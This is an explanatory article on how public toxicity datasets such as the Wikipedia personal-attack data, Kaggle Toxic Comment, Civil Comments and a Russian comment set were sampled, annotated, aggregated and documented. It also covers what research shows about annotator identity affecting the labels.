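# Undocumented annotators and unverifiable labels in public toxicity datasets, and what documentation should record

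## How does an online comment come to be labelled toxic?

A public toxicity dataset is a collection of online comments, each labelled according to whether people judged it toxic. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind several of the most used datasets, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The people who judge the comments, called annotators, may be crowdworkers, students, researchers or a site's own moderators. Many datasets circulate with little or no record of who the annotators were, what instructions they had or how much they agreed, so users cannot tell how good the labels are.

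Developers use the labels mainly to train classifiers, programs that score new comments for toxicity. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to assembling training text for language models, describes a classifier trained on 320,000 examples from two Jigsaw datasets. Such classifiers can filter a language model's training text. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), reports using two of them to remove toxic material. Researchers also set labelled comments aside as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems. Others use toxicity datasets to examine language models directly. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) measured how well models recognised toxic text and how readily they produced it, and found that filtering the training data for toxicity reduced both.

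Suppose someone posts this comment on the discussion page of an encyclopedia article: "Did you even open the source before you deleted my paragraph? Lazy." The comment is mild, with no swearing or slurs, and sensible readers could disagree about whether it is rude enough to count as toxic. A series of decisions, made by people the data's users will probably never meet, determines whether it enters a dataset as toxic, as harmless or not at all.

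### Collection and selection

Someone first has to choose a site to collect comments from. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive and offensive language and found that 70 drew on Twitter (now X), 13 on the comment sections of news sites and only three on Wikipedia. The best-described case of a comment like the invented one comes from *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study of personal attacks among Wikipedia editors. The researchers extracted 63 million comments, written between 2004 and 2015, from English Wikipedia's discussion pages.

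A later user needs to know the site and the dates, partly because manners differ between sites and partly because moderators have often removed the worst posts before researchers collect the data. They also need to know how much of the conversation accompanied the comment, since a word like "lazy" reads differently between old friends than between strangers. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) reviewed 63 datasets and found only three whose annotators seemed to have seen the whole thread.

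Paying people to judge all 63 million comments would be too expensive, so the researchers labelled a subset. Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 comments at random, which would have given the invented comment a chance of roughly one in 1,700. Annotators judged 0.9% of this random sample to be attacks, too few to train a classifier well. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Annotators judged 16.9% of these to be attacks, which brought the share in the combined data to 11.7%. If the person who wrote "Lazy" had been blocked for a personal attack, the comment would have been much more likely to be selected.

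Other datasets are collected by keyword search, as were 73 of the 135 in the survey by Wang and colleagues. A search for slurs would miss the invented comment, and a classifier trained on the results would get few examples of rudeness in polite vocabulary. Vidgen and Derczynski report that on average 36.7% of the content in the datasets they reviewed was abusive, and they put the rate in ordinary online talk at probably under 1%. The proportion of toxic comments in a dataset therefore depends mostly on how the comments were sampled. Sampling can also cause problems that do not show up in these percentages. Vidgen and Derczynski cite a re-examination of one widely used Twitter dataset, which found that two users had written 70% of the sexist posts and one user had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on those data by learning to recognise the writing of about three people.

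### What the annotators are asked

The dataset's makers next decide what labels are available and write the annotation guidelines, which contain the definitions, examples and question wording that annotators receive. The invented comment is not hate speech, since it attacks no group, but it might be a personal attack, and it might be toxic in Jigsaw's sense if an annotator thinks an editor would leave over it. Wulczyn and colleagues tested several versions of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" This is a reasonable way to choose, but the question that people answer most consistently may not be the one that a site's moderators care about.

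The wording reflects a choice that many dataset makers never state. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one fixed standard regardless of their own opinion, from descriptive annotation, in which they give that opinion. If prescriptive guidelines exempt criticism of someone's editing, the correct label for the invented comment is "not toxic", and an annotator who took offence and marked it toxic has made a mistake. The comment has no correct label under descriptive annotation, so an annotator can be wrong only by misreporting their own view.

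Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 crowdworkers. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.20 in the opinion group, 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 in the group with the short definition. The researchers deliberately chose posts on which earlier annotators had split, so the low figures exaggerate how much people disagree over ordinary posts. The comparison between groups is still valid, and it suggests that a one-sentence definition does little to get annotators to apply the same standard.

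Many datasets combine fixed rules with annotators' own judgement. Röttger and colleagues found one that gave annotators eleven detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was the use of a "problematic" hashtag, which annotators had to interpret for themselves. Users can spot this only by reading the guidelines, and 27 of the 63 datasets reviewed by Vidgen and Derczynski had no published guidelines. Another 20 had only a brief summary. Without the guidelines, a user can't tell whether a "toxic" label records a breach of a rule or an annotator's reaction.

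### Annotators and their disagreements

In the same review, experts or trained workers had labelled 28 of the datasets, crowdworkers 21 and professional moderators three, with the rest mixed or artificial. Vidgen and Derczynski note that "expert" can mean an undergraduate with modest training or a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice, so users of a dataset need to know more than the annotators' job title. What the labels mean also depends on where the annotators came from, which languages they speak and how the dataset's makers screened them.

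Wulczyn and colleagues hired their annotators through Crowdflower, a platform for small paid tasks. Each worker had to pass a ten-question test, and further test questions were mixed in with the real comments at a rate of one in ten. Workers whose accuracy on these fell below 70% lost access to the task, which removed about the worst 2%. Because someone has to fix the correct answers in advance, test questions act as a second, less visible set of guidelines. If the researchers had included the invented comment as a test question with the answer "not an attack", workers who honestly found it insulting would have been marked wrong and come closer to losing access.

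Suppose ten annotators, the minimum in the Wikipedia study, read the comment and three of them mark it toxic. The ten judgements, each stored with a pseudonymous annotator number, are annotator-level labels. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which annotators give the same comments the same labels. Wulczyn and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which can be used when different people label different comments. They found an alpha of 0.45, in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour.

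The three votes for "toxic" may have different causes. One annotator may think that calling a stranger lazy is contemptuous, another may have pressed the wrong button, and the third may have misread the instructions and flagged every comment that criticises anyone. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines human label variation as people assigning different labels for valid reasons, and annotation error as people assigning labels for invalid reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) counts carelessness, misunderstood instructions and interface faults among the invalid reasons. A label error is therefore a label that is wrong under the dataset's own guidelines, while reasonable disagreement occurs when annotators all understand the task and still see the comment differently.

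The three votes look identical in the data file. Weber-Genzel and colleagues were able to separate error from variation only by collecting more information. Their annotators explained every label and then, in a second round, judged whether each explanation was valid. They did this for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It is hard to say how much of the disagreement in toxicity data is error. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets in which people rated or compared chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If the pattern in toxicity labels is at all similar, a user who treats every split vote as noise discards mostly real differences of opinion.

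### From ten judgements to one label

Most datasets reduce the several judgements to a single aggregated label. Of the 135 that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators and eight held meetings to settle disputes. Nine discarded the comments on which annotators disagreed, which makes for tidy data without the hard cases. The fate of the invented comment depends on the rule, and so does that of a slightly ruder one that divides the annotators evenly:

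| Rule | 3 of 10 say toxic | 5 of 10 say toxic |
|---|---|---|
| More than half must say toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| At least half must say toxic | not toxic | toxic |
| Keep the share of annotators as a score | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Keep only unanimous comments | left out | left out |

The "at least half" rule appears on Hugging Face's page for a large set of news comments, where the competition label marks a comment as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5. Perspective API, Google's commercial toxicity classifier, is instead trained on the share of annotators who find a text toxic. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of a text that three of ten annotators find toxic and that enters training with a score of 0.3. Wulczyn and colleagues trained the same classifiers on majority labels and on shares, and those trained on shares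 were better even at predicting the majority label. The gain was small for their best model, from 95.90 to 96.59 on a measure where 100 means that the model ranks every attack above every harmless comment.

Dataset users need to know how many annotators rated each comment, as well as the rule for combining their votes. One toxic vote out of three gives a score of 0.33, and three out of ten give 0.3. The scores are similar, but the one from ten annotators is much stronger evidence of what people think.

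### Release and copying

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail at which dataset makers publish labels. For the invented comment, the first and most common level would give only a 0. The second would give the split, three against seven. The third would give all ten judgements with annotator numbers, and the fourth would add facts about each annotator, such as age or gender. The split shows that the annotators disagreed, but a user needs the individual judgements to check whether the three who objected to "Lazy" also objected to half of the other comments they labelled.

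Some dataset makers publish labels and post IDs without the text, so each user has to fetch the posts from the platform, where some may no longer be available. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset lost more than 60% of its content within twelve months, and they point out that abusive posts tend to disappear first. A mild comment like the invented one would probably outlast ruder ones, so the remaining dataset would become less abusive over time.

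When people copy a released dataset to another site, they may leave out the record of how it was annotated. Figshare's *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, an original release of Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels, includes judgements from multiple crowdworkers, some demographic data about each worker and links to documentation. Jigsaw also released Wikipedia comments for a competition on the data science site Kaggle, with one majority label for toxicity and five for subtypes such as threats and insults. TensorFlow's *wikipedia toxicity subtypes* is a replica of the competition data and directs readers to both Kaggle and Figshare. The dataset card (the description page) for Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* links only to Kaggle, and its entries for the annotation process and the annotators' identity contain only the placeholder "[More Information Needed]", so a user who starts there sees labels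 of zero or one without learning who assigned them or how. Users who trace the data back to Figshare still find only part of the annotation record, because that release covers whether a comment was judged toxic or healthy but none of the five subtypes.

Dataset users then decide how to apply the labels. In *Dolma*, a comment tagged only as obscene counts as harmless in the training data for one of two classifiers and as a positive example for the other.

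### Three ways for a fact to be missing

An empty entry on a dataset card can mean that nobody recorded the fact, even in careful work. Röttger and colleagues published a detailed statement about their experiment that gave the annotators' country, gender and pay, and noted that they had recorded no other demographics. If nobody asked the ten readers of the invented comment for their first language, the dataset's makers cannot supply it later. Re-annotation, in which new people label the same comments, would provide information only about the new people.

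A dataset's makers may also have the missing information but not have released it, so it is worth writing to them. HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, at first contained only the mean of five annotators' scores, and Xu and colleagues report that a later update added the individual scores.

In other cases, the dataset's creators published the annotation details but later copies omitted them, as happened with the Wikipedia comments. These details can be recovered by tracing the dataset back to its first publication. Licences show how common such losses can be. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of popular datasets, found that 66% of the licences it analysed on Hugging Face were in a different category of permitted use from the one the original author had chosen. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for annotation records, although the same people handle them.

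In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) sampled 321 Hugging Face dataset cards and found information about annotators on 12% of them. Some of the information missing from the other 88% may be in a paper or on another site, so a survey of cards alone cannot establish whether it is gone or recorded elsewhere.

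### Bad labels and labels of unknown quality

These gaps can leave a label's quality unknown, because nobody outside the original project can compare the label with the guidelines. They don't show that the label is wrong. To establish that, somebody has to find a mistake by making the comparison, or at least by rereading the comment. Skilled, well-instructed annotators may have labelled an undocumented dataset, and full documentation may reveal that a dataset is poor.

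The guidelines matter most here, because a label can only be judged wrong relative to them. Suppose the invented comment is labelled 0. If the guidelines class remarks about a person's laziness as toxic, the label is an error and the user can correct it. If they asked for personal opinion, the 0 means that most of the annotators did not mind the comment. Some labels would be wrong under any guidelines, such as "toxic" on a plain thank-you note, and a user can find those by reading the comments. But without the guidelines, a user can neither confirm nor correct the label on the comment about laziness.

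## What is known about the people who labelled the most used datasets?

Jigsaw helped produce three of the most used English datasets: Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, the Kaggle dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and the news comments known as Civil Comments. Their annotation records differ widely. One Russian dataset that researchers and software developers have reused has no original annotation record.

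### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

The 115,737 comments from the study of personal attacks have the fullest record. Wulczyn and colleagues published their question with all its answer options. Annotators could mark an attack as aimed at the recipient ("you suck"), aimed at a third party ("Bob sucks"), reported or quoted ("Bob said Henri sucks") or of another kind, or they could answer that the comment was not an attack or harassment. The question does not define an attack, so annotators had to rely on the short examples for much of their guidance.

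The researchers also explained why they collected ten judgements per comment. They obtained 20 judgements on each of 8,000 comments, split them at random into groups, and measured how well one group predicted the majority view of ten other annotators. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, a single annotator scored 88.5, a group of three scored 95.5 and a group of ten scored 98.5. A label from ten people is therefore highly repeatable if the next ten come from the same pool, but the experiment doesn't show whether Wikipedia's own editors would agree with them.

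The test questions, which workers had to answer with at least 70% accuracy, contained a balance of attacks and harmless comments. Only 11.7% of the comments in the dataset were attacks, so if the questions had been drawn in the same proportions, a worker who clicked "not an attack" every time would have been right about 88% of the time. On an evenly balanced set, the same worker would score 50% and lose access to the task. The researchers also discarded judgements that marked the same comment as both an attack and not an attack, and dropped comments that most workers had flagged as not being in English.

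Agreement between annotators, measured by an alpha of 0.45, is well below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions from prescriptive annotation, as Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues note in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (2025). Annotators nevertheless agreed about most comments. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If about 12% of judgements were "attack", two judgements taken at random from the data would differ about 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). An alpha of 0.45 then implies that two people reading the same comment differed about 12% of the time. Since most of the comments are plainly harmless, these disagreements are probably concentrated among the borderline ones, where a user most needs a dependable label.

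Christopher Phipps and Robert Munro argued publicly about the quality control in December 2017, shortly after Kaggle opened a competition with Wikipedia comments. Phipps, a blogger, at first wrote in *Putting the Linguistics into Kaggle Competitions* (The Lousy Linguist, 2017) that the researchers had done little to measure agreement and had relied on ten test questions. Munro (2017), who worked at Crowdflower, replied that those were only the entry test. Because hidden test questions made up a tenth of the later work, Munro reasoned, the researchers must have had hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers. Munro added that three to five judgements per item is more common than ten. Phipps corrected the post.

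Munro is right about the procedure but too generous in some conclusions. Munro put the chance of deliberately bad or misinterpreted results at under one in a million, without giving a calculation. That is about the chance that ten annotators, each correct three times in four, are all wrong about the same comment. Under the same assumptions, six or more of the ten would be wrong about one comment in 50, enough to produce a wrong majority label. Both calculations also assume that people make mistakes independently. Annotators who share a misunderstanding will make the same mistake, and test questions won't catch it if the person who wrote the answers shares it too. Munro also called an alpha of 0.45 "good agreement", which is generous by the usual threshold, though fair compared with similar projects.

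The two writers agreed that the annotators were an unusual group. Phipps found released details of the age, gender, education and first language of 3,591 workers. Only 18% were native speakers of English, 65% were men, 54% were under 30, and 68% had a degree or professional education. Phipps concluded that the labels show what "young, educated, non-native English speaking men" think is toxic. That conclusion is too strong, because if the four characteristics were unrelated, only about a fifth of the workers would have had all of them. The percentages also count workers rather than judgements, and some people label many more comments than others. But most of the workers were clearly judging rudeness in a second language, which someone who read only the paper would not have known.

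Munro proposed using the released data to deal with the imbalance. Researchers could test whether men and women, or native and non-native speakers, labelled differently, and if so recalculate each label from equal numbers from each group. Few other toxicity datasets allow this. But if women made 35% of the judgements, only about a quarter of comments would have the five women needed for an even split of ten annotators, so most balanced labels would have to use fewer people. If native speakers made 18%, about one comment in seven would have no native speakers.

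Neither Phipps nor Munro mentions any record of the workers' countries or whether they had edited Wikipedia. Wulczyn and colleagues described their 4,053 annotators as people "whom we know little about", and warned that the workers' idea of a personal attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's. Phipps counted 462 fewer annotators, so the demographic file probably doesn't cover everyone.

Some later users have overlooked the individual judgements. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) needed data showing how far annotators disagreed. They rejected the Wikipedia data partly because, they wrote, it lacked the percentage of people who found each comment toxic. Anyone can calculate that percentage from the judgements on Figshare. Their sounder objection was that annotators agreed almost completely about most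 comments, which left little disagreement to study.

### The Kaggle Toxic Comment labels

Phipps was writing about the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, whose files contain six yes/no labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Phipps quoted Kaggle's data page, which described the comments as "labeled by human raters for toxic behavior".

Phipps looked for the missing details but found no example of anyone asking annotators for these six labels. The personal attacks paper described a different task, and the project's own annotation notes seemed to as well. Phipps wondered whether somebody had assembled the labels afterwards from several tasks on the same comments. Lucas Dixon, one of the researchers behind the personal attacks study, replied under the post and agreed with nearly all of the criticism. Dixon called the set of labels a "first approximation"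 to the idea of toxicity, with much overlap between categories, but did not explain how the labels were collected.

The record of the personal attacks study cannot be assumed to cover the competition data as well. Munro made that assumption when defending the competition data's quality control, and TensorFlow cites the personal attacks paper for its copy of the data. The comments come from the same site, and the workers and checks may have been similar. But an alpha for "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" does not measure agreement on the label "obscene", which can apply to a comment that attacks nobody.

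Jigsaw later reported, on a page listing its research, that about 5,000 crowdworkers rated the comments for toxicity, compared with about 4,000 for the personal attacks data. The difference suggests a separate round of annotation. The page mentions four subtypes of toxicity, but the files have five labels besides "toxic", perhaps because Jigsaw regarded severe toxicity as a degree and not a type. The page also directs readers to the Figshare release, which does not cover the subtypes.

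In 2020 the researcher Sergey Smetanin gave new annotators a set of instructions for labelling toxicity and its subtypes, and attributed the instructions to this competition. A user who found them would still need to establish whether the original workers had seen the same version.

The dataset card on Hugging Face has only placeholders for annotation details. As of August 2024, its title was "Dataset Card for [Dataset Name]" and the space for a paper was blank. The card credits a Hugging Face user, Tigrex161, with adding the dataset. Its only substantial warning is that comments containing swearing or insults are likely to be classed as toxic whatever the tone or intent, even when the writer is joking or being self-deprecating. The card does not specify whether the guidelines required annotators to treat swearing this way. Another user's copy on Hugging Face has the same unfinished title.

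Jigsaw extended the format to other languages in a later competition. TensorFlow describes its copy of the dataset as 71,812 Wikipedia comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French, each labelled for toxicity by majority vote. The description does not identify the annotators for any language or give the number of votes behind each label.

Researchers still use the English data. Pachinger and colleagues drew on it for a dataset of 1,983 newly annotated comments, published in November 2025. They describe the original annotators as "human raters" who labelled the comments "for toxic behavior", which is almost word for word what Kaggle wrote eight years earlier.

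### Civil Comments

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the company closed, it left an open archive of public comments, and Jigsaw paid crowdworkers to label them. TensorFlow lists just under two million comments with seven labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content. Each label is the fraction of annotators who applied it. Roughly a quarter of the comments also have labels for the groups they mention, such as women, Muslims or people with disabilities.

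The files also give the number of annotators behind each fraction. The first training example on Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* is a friendly comment with a toxicity score of 0 from four annotators. If a comment is less clear-cut and a fifth of all readers would find it toxic, a group of four annotators would all rate it non-toxic 41% of the time, and a group of ten would do so 11% of the time. So many scores of exactly 0 must belong to comments that some members of a larger panel would have called toxic.

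Toxic comments also tend to have more annotators. Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments that at least ten people had labelled, which left 388,151. Toxic comments made up 7.9% of the original data and 38.5% of this subset, so most toxic comments had ten or more annotators, compared with about one in eight of the others. The researchers had also merged in a related Jigsaw dataset with more judgements per comment, which may explain a little of the difference. The rest is probably because Jigsaw sent suspicious comments to more people. A user who keeps only comments with many annotators therefore gets a much more toxic dataset, and the dataset card does not mention this.

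In 2019 Jigsaw released the individual judgements, which came from almost 9,000 people, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Three to ten annotators saw most comments, but up to thousands saw some, because of what Jigsaw called "sampling and strategies" for improving accuracy. The comments that thousands of people labelled look very much like test questions, though that is a guess. VentureBeat's article does not explain the strategies or report how many workers failed any such tests.

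The individual judgements contain little information about the people who made them. VentureBeat reported how many annotators there were, but not their countries, ages, first languages or training. Jigsaw's researchers suggested that future work might weight annotators by expertise or background. Outsiders can weight them by how they voted, but weighting by background requires information missing from the published descriptions.

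A large number of annotators can give a false impression of diversity. Villate-Castillo and colleagues observed that toxicity datasets often lack information about annotators' backgrounds, but praised this dataset because its 8,899 annotators provide opinions from "different backgrounds, ethnicities, genders, and ages". They cite no demographic data to support this. They may be right, but there were also thousands of Wikipedia workers, of whom two-thirds were men and fewer than a fifth were native English speakers.

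The annotation guidelines are easier to trace than the annotators, though again not from the dataset card. In May 2024, Hugging Face's card had placeholders under annotation process and annotators, and it listed the citation as unavailable. Jigsaw refers readers to the Kaggle page and a 2019 paper by Daniel Borkan and colleagues for the annotation scheme, and TensorFlow gives that paper as the citation. The Hugging Face copy has the same comments and labels as the TensorFlow copy, but its card did not direct users to the paper.

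According to TensorFlow's page, the annotators also labelled each comment without seeing the one it replied to, which matters when interpreting the labels. A later subset of 9,969 comments has labels from people who did see the earlier comment. Another subset, labelled for covert offensiveness such as sarcasm and coded language, carries a June 2022 warning that the data may change because of "a potential data quality issue", but the warning does not describe the issue.

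### Russian comments posted by individuals

Jigsaw's datasets at least have an identifiable maker, but individuals also collect comments from websites, attach labels and post the result. The best-attested example is "Russian Language Toxic Comments", which a user called blackmoon posted on Kaggle in 2019. It contains 14,412 comments from 2ch, an anonymous message board, and Pikabu, a site where users post and vote on stories. According to the Hugging Face page for a classifier trained on the data, 4,826 comments are toxic and 9,586 are non-toxic.

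The dataset came without a description of how it was made. Users did not know how many people had labelled the comments or what definition of toxicity they had used. They also did not know whether a person had read every comment, because the binary labels could have come from matching comments against a word list.

Smetanin checked the labels before training the classifier. Russian speakers on the crowdsourcing platform Yandex.Toloka relabelled 3,000 of the comments, following Jigsaw's instructions. Three to eight people judged each comment. Smetanin set control questions, excluded workers who answered them wrongly, and restricted those who worked too fast or repeatedly failed a test to detect bots. To combine the judgements, Smetanin used the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each annotator's reliability from everyone's answers and gives more weight to the more reliable annotators.

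The new annotators agreed closely with one another, with an alpha of 0.81. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two sets of labels, was 0.68 between the new labels and the original ones. Smetanin had decided in advance to accept the dataset if agreement was "substantial" or better on a common scale for interpreting kappa, and 0.68 counts as substantial.

The check makes random or careless labelling unlikely, because such labels would not match a new panel's so well. The original labeller clearly had an idea of toxicity close to Jigsaw's. Yet a kappa of 0.68 leaves a lot of disagreement. If both sets of labels had the same proportion of toxic comments as the whole dataset, they would have differed on about 14% of comments, or some 430 of the 3,000. At that rate, a new panel would reverse the labels of about 2,000 comments in the full dataset. Some of those original labels would be mistakes,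 and others would be correct under a definition that nobody outside the original project has seen. The alpha of 0.81 doesn't show how many are mistakes, because it measures agreement only among the new annotators.

Saitov and Derczynski (2021), in *Abusive Language Recognition in Russian*, combined the same Kaggle comments with 1,385 Russian subtitles from the television series *South Park*. They described their subtitle annotators as male university students in their twenties and native Russian speakers, and reported a kappa of 0.68 among three of them (the match with Smetanin's figure is a coincidence). There is no equivalent description of the people who labelled the Kaggle comments, which make up 91% of the combined data.

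Saitov and Derczynski also report a different split of the Kaggle comments. They list 5,597 as abusive and 8,815 as non-abusive, which gives the same total of 14,412 but 771 more abusive comments. They write that the data "was also annotated", which could equally mean that they relabelled it under their own definition of abuse or that it already had labels. If it already had labels, the two papers used different versions. A version number or a short note on the changes would have resolved this.

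The labels have since been used more widely. In November 2023, Spark NLP's *Russian rubert_toxic_pikabu_2ch* (2023) made a classifier by Smetanin available through a software library, with the aim of "scalability and production-readiness". The classifier's name includes both source sites. Developers can now build it into a product with a few lines of code, so the judgements of whoever labelled the comments before 2019 may affect what Russian speakers are allowed to post on other sites.

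A second Russian dataset, the *Toxic Russian Comments Dataset* on Hugging Face, has lost some detail in copying. Its comments come from the social network ok.ru and were first used in a competition on a platform called All Cups. Competitors had to assign each comment at least one of four classes, representing different levels of toxicity. The Hugging Face copy, which points to another person's upload on Kaggle, has only two values, neutral and toxic. Someone merged the classes along the way, so users of the copy cannot separate the mildest comments labelled toxic from the most serious.

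### Moderators' decisions as labels

Some dataset makers use a website's existing moderation decisions as labels, either instead of hiring annotators or as well as hiring them. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* offers German news comments labelled by both moderators and crowdworkers. Moderators have advantages over strangers paid a few cents to read each comment in isolation, because moderators know their site and its regular users, and their decisions had consequences at the time.

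But the same paper explains that news companies moderate because offensive comments drive readers away and because the law can punish companies for leaving such comments online. A rejection may therefore reflect legal risk or the publisher's commercial interests as much as the rudeness of the comment. To interpret it, a user of the dataset needs the site's rules from that period, which take the place of annotation guidelines.

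Approval is harder still to interpret, because moderators miss some harmful comments. Wulczyn and colleagues used their classifier to find personal attacks on Wikipedia in 2015. After correcting for the classifier's false alarms, they estimated that only 17.9% of attacks led to a warning or block for the writer within seven days. If a dataset's maker had used warnings and blocks as labels, more than four in five attacks would have been labelled harmless. Deletions might have been a better label, but the researchers did not count them. A maker who uses moderators' decisions should at least record whether a moderator read each approved comment.

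In Civil Comments, the plugin's decision on a comment can contradict the crowdworkers' scores. The files record both, with the decision given as "approved" or "rejected". The first comment in the training data is friendly and ends with "Really great idea, well done!" None of its four annotators found it toxic, but its status is "rejected" according to the coding on Hugging Face's card, which gives no reason. TensorFlow notes that the original archive included civility labels from the commenters themselves, so the decision may have come partly from other readers, whose standards, like the crowdworkers', are undocumented.

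### The records compared

The table shows what users can find out about the annotators of the four main datasets. "Unknown" means that the dataset's published description does not give these details.

| | Wikipedia personal attacks | Kaggle Toxic Comment | Civil Comments | Russian Language Toxic Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comments** | 115,737 | 223,549 in TensorFlow's copy | about 2 million | 14,412 |
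| **Annotators** | 4,053 crowdworkers; age, gender, education and first language for most | about 5,000 crowdworkers rated toxicity; unclear who assigned the subtypes | almost 9,000 crowdworkers; backgrounds unknown | unknown |
| **Guidelines** | exact question and answer options published | instructions attributed to the competition exist; not on the dataset card | Jigsaw refers users to Kaggle and a 2019 paper; not on the dataset card | unknown |
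| **Quality control** | entry test, hidden test questions, 70% threshold | unknown for the six labels | "strategies" to improve accuracy, without details | unknown |
| **Judgements per comment** | at least 10 | unknown for the six labels | usually 3 to 10, sometimes thousands | unknown |
| **Agreement** | alpha 0.45 | unknown for the six labels | users can calculate it from individual judgements | unknown; kappa 0.68 between old and new labels on 3,000 comments |
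| **Form of the labels** | individual judgements | six majority labels; individual judgements of toxicity on Figshare | fractions, with individual judgements released later | one yes/no label |

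## Do the labels depend on who annotates and on the instructions?

When researchers ask different people about the same comments, or change the question while keeping the comments fixed, the labels change, mostly on comments that already divide people. The gaps in the annotation records therefore matter. Researchers agree less about the role of demographic traits, which are linked to how often a group calls comments toxic but may do little to predict how any one member will label a comment.

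### Differences between groups

The largest study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Participants rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in sets of 20, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings. The researchers deliberately included many comments of the kind that had divided people in a pilot, and all five participants gave the same rating on only 15% of them.

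The researchers then estimated how each trait affected the odds that a participant would rate a random comment from the collection at least "moderately toxic", holding the participant's other recorded traits constant. The odds for LGBTQ+ participants were 1.64 times those for other participants. The odds ratio was 1.84 for people who considered religion very important compared with those who considered it unimportant, 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content, 1.33 for parents and 1.13 for members of racial or ethnic minorities. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals. Participants reported their own experiences of toxic content after rating the comments, so the ratings may have influenced those answers.

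### What an odds ratio means for the final labels

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If an annotator has a 30% chance of rating a comment toxic, the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.64 raises those odds to 0.70, which corresponds to a chance of 41%. The ratio therefore does not mean that 64% of labels would change, or that LGBTQ+ annotators call 64% more comments toxic.

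The effect on an aggregated label also depends on how many annotators belong to the group and how close the vote is. The table applies the ratio to four comments, each labeled by the majority vote of five annotators who vote independently.

| Chance that a non-LGBTQ+ annotator says toxic | Chance that an LGBTQ+ annotator says toxic | Toxic majority, no LGBTQ+ annotators | Toxic majority, one of five | Toxic majority, all five |
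|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 41% | 16% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | 55% | 72% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | 99% | over 99% |

About 16% of Kumar and colleagues' participants were LGBTQ+, so a typical panel of five would have included at most one. Adding that person raises the chance of a toxic label on an evenly balanced comment by five percentage points and barely affects the obvious cases, so a dataset of mostly harmless comments would keep nearly all its labels. But the ratio is an average over the whole collection, and it could be close to 1 for most comments and much higher for a few, such as those about gay people.

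### Comments about the annotators' own group

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) used 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third were chosen as neutral. Five African American annotators, five LGBTQ annotators and five from neither group rated every comment.

The average differences were small. The odds that LGBTQ annotators would call a comment more toxic were 1.04 times those of the control group, and African American annotators did not differ significantly from the control group on toxicity. The largest gap was on threats, where the odds ratio for African American annotators was 1.40. Yet on about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from either identity group differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these differences were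 positive and others negative, so they nearly cancelled out overall.

An average near zero can therefore hide real disagreement, but 12% is too high an estimate of the effect of identity because some of the differences will be due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two groups of five drawn from the same pool would differ by a point or more over a tenth of the time. A second control group would have shown how much of the 12% was chance. Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, and take this as support for recruiting annotators from the groups concerned. But they had selected two-thirds of all the comments because they mentioned an identity, so 71% is only slightly more than one would expect.

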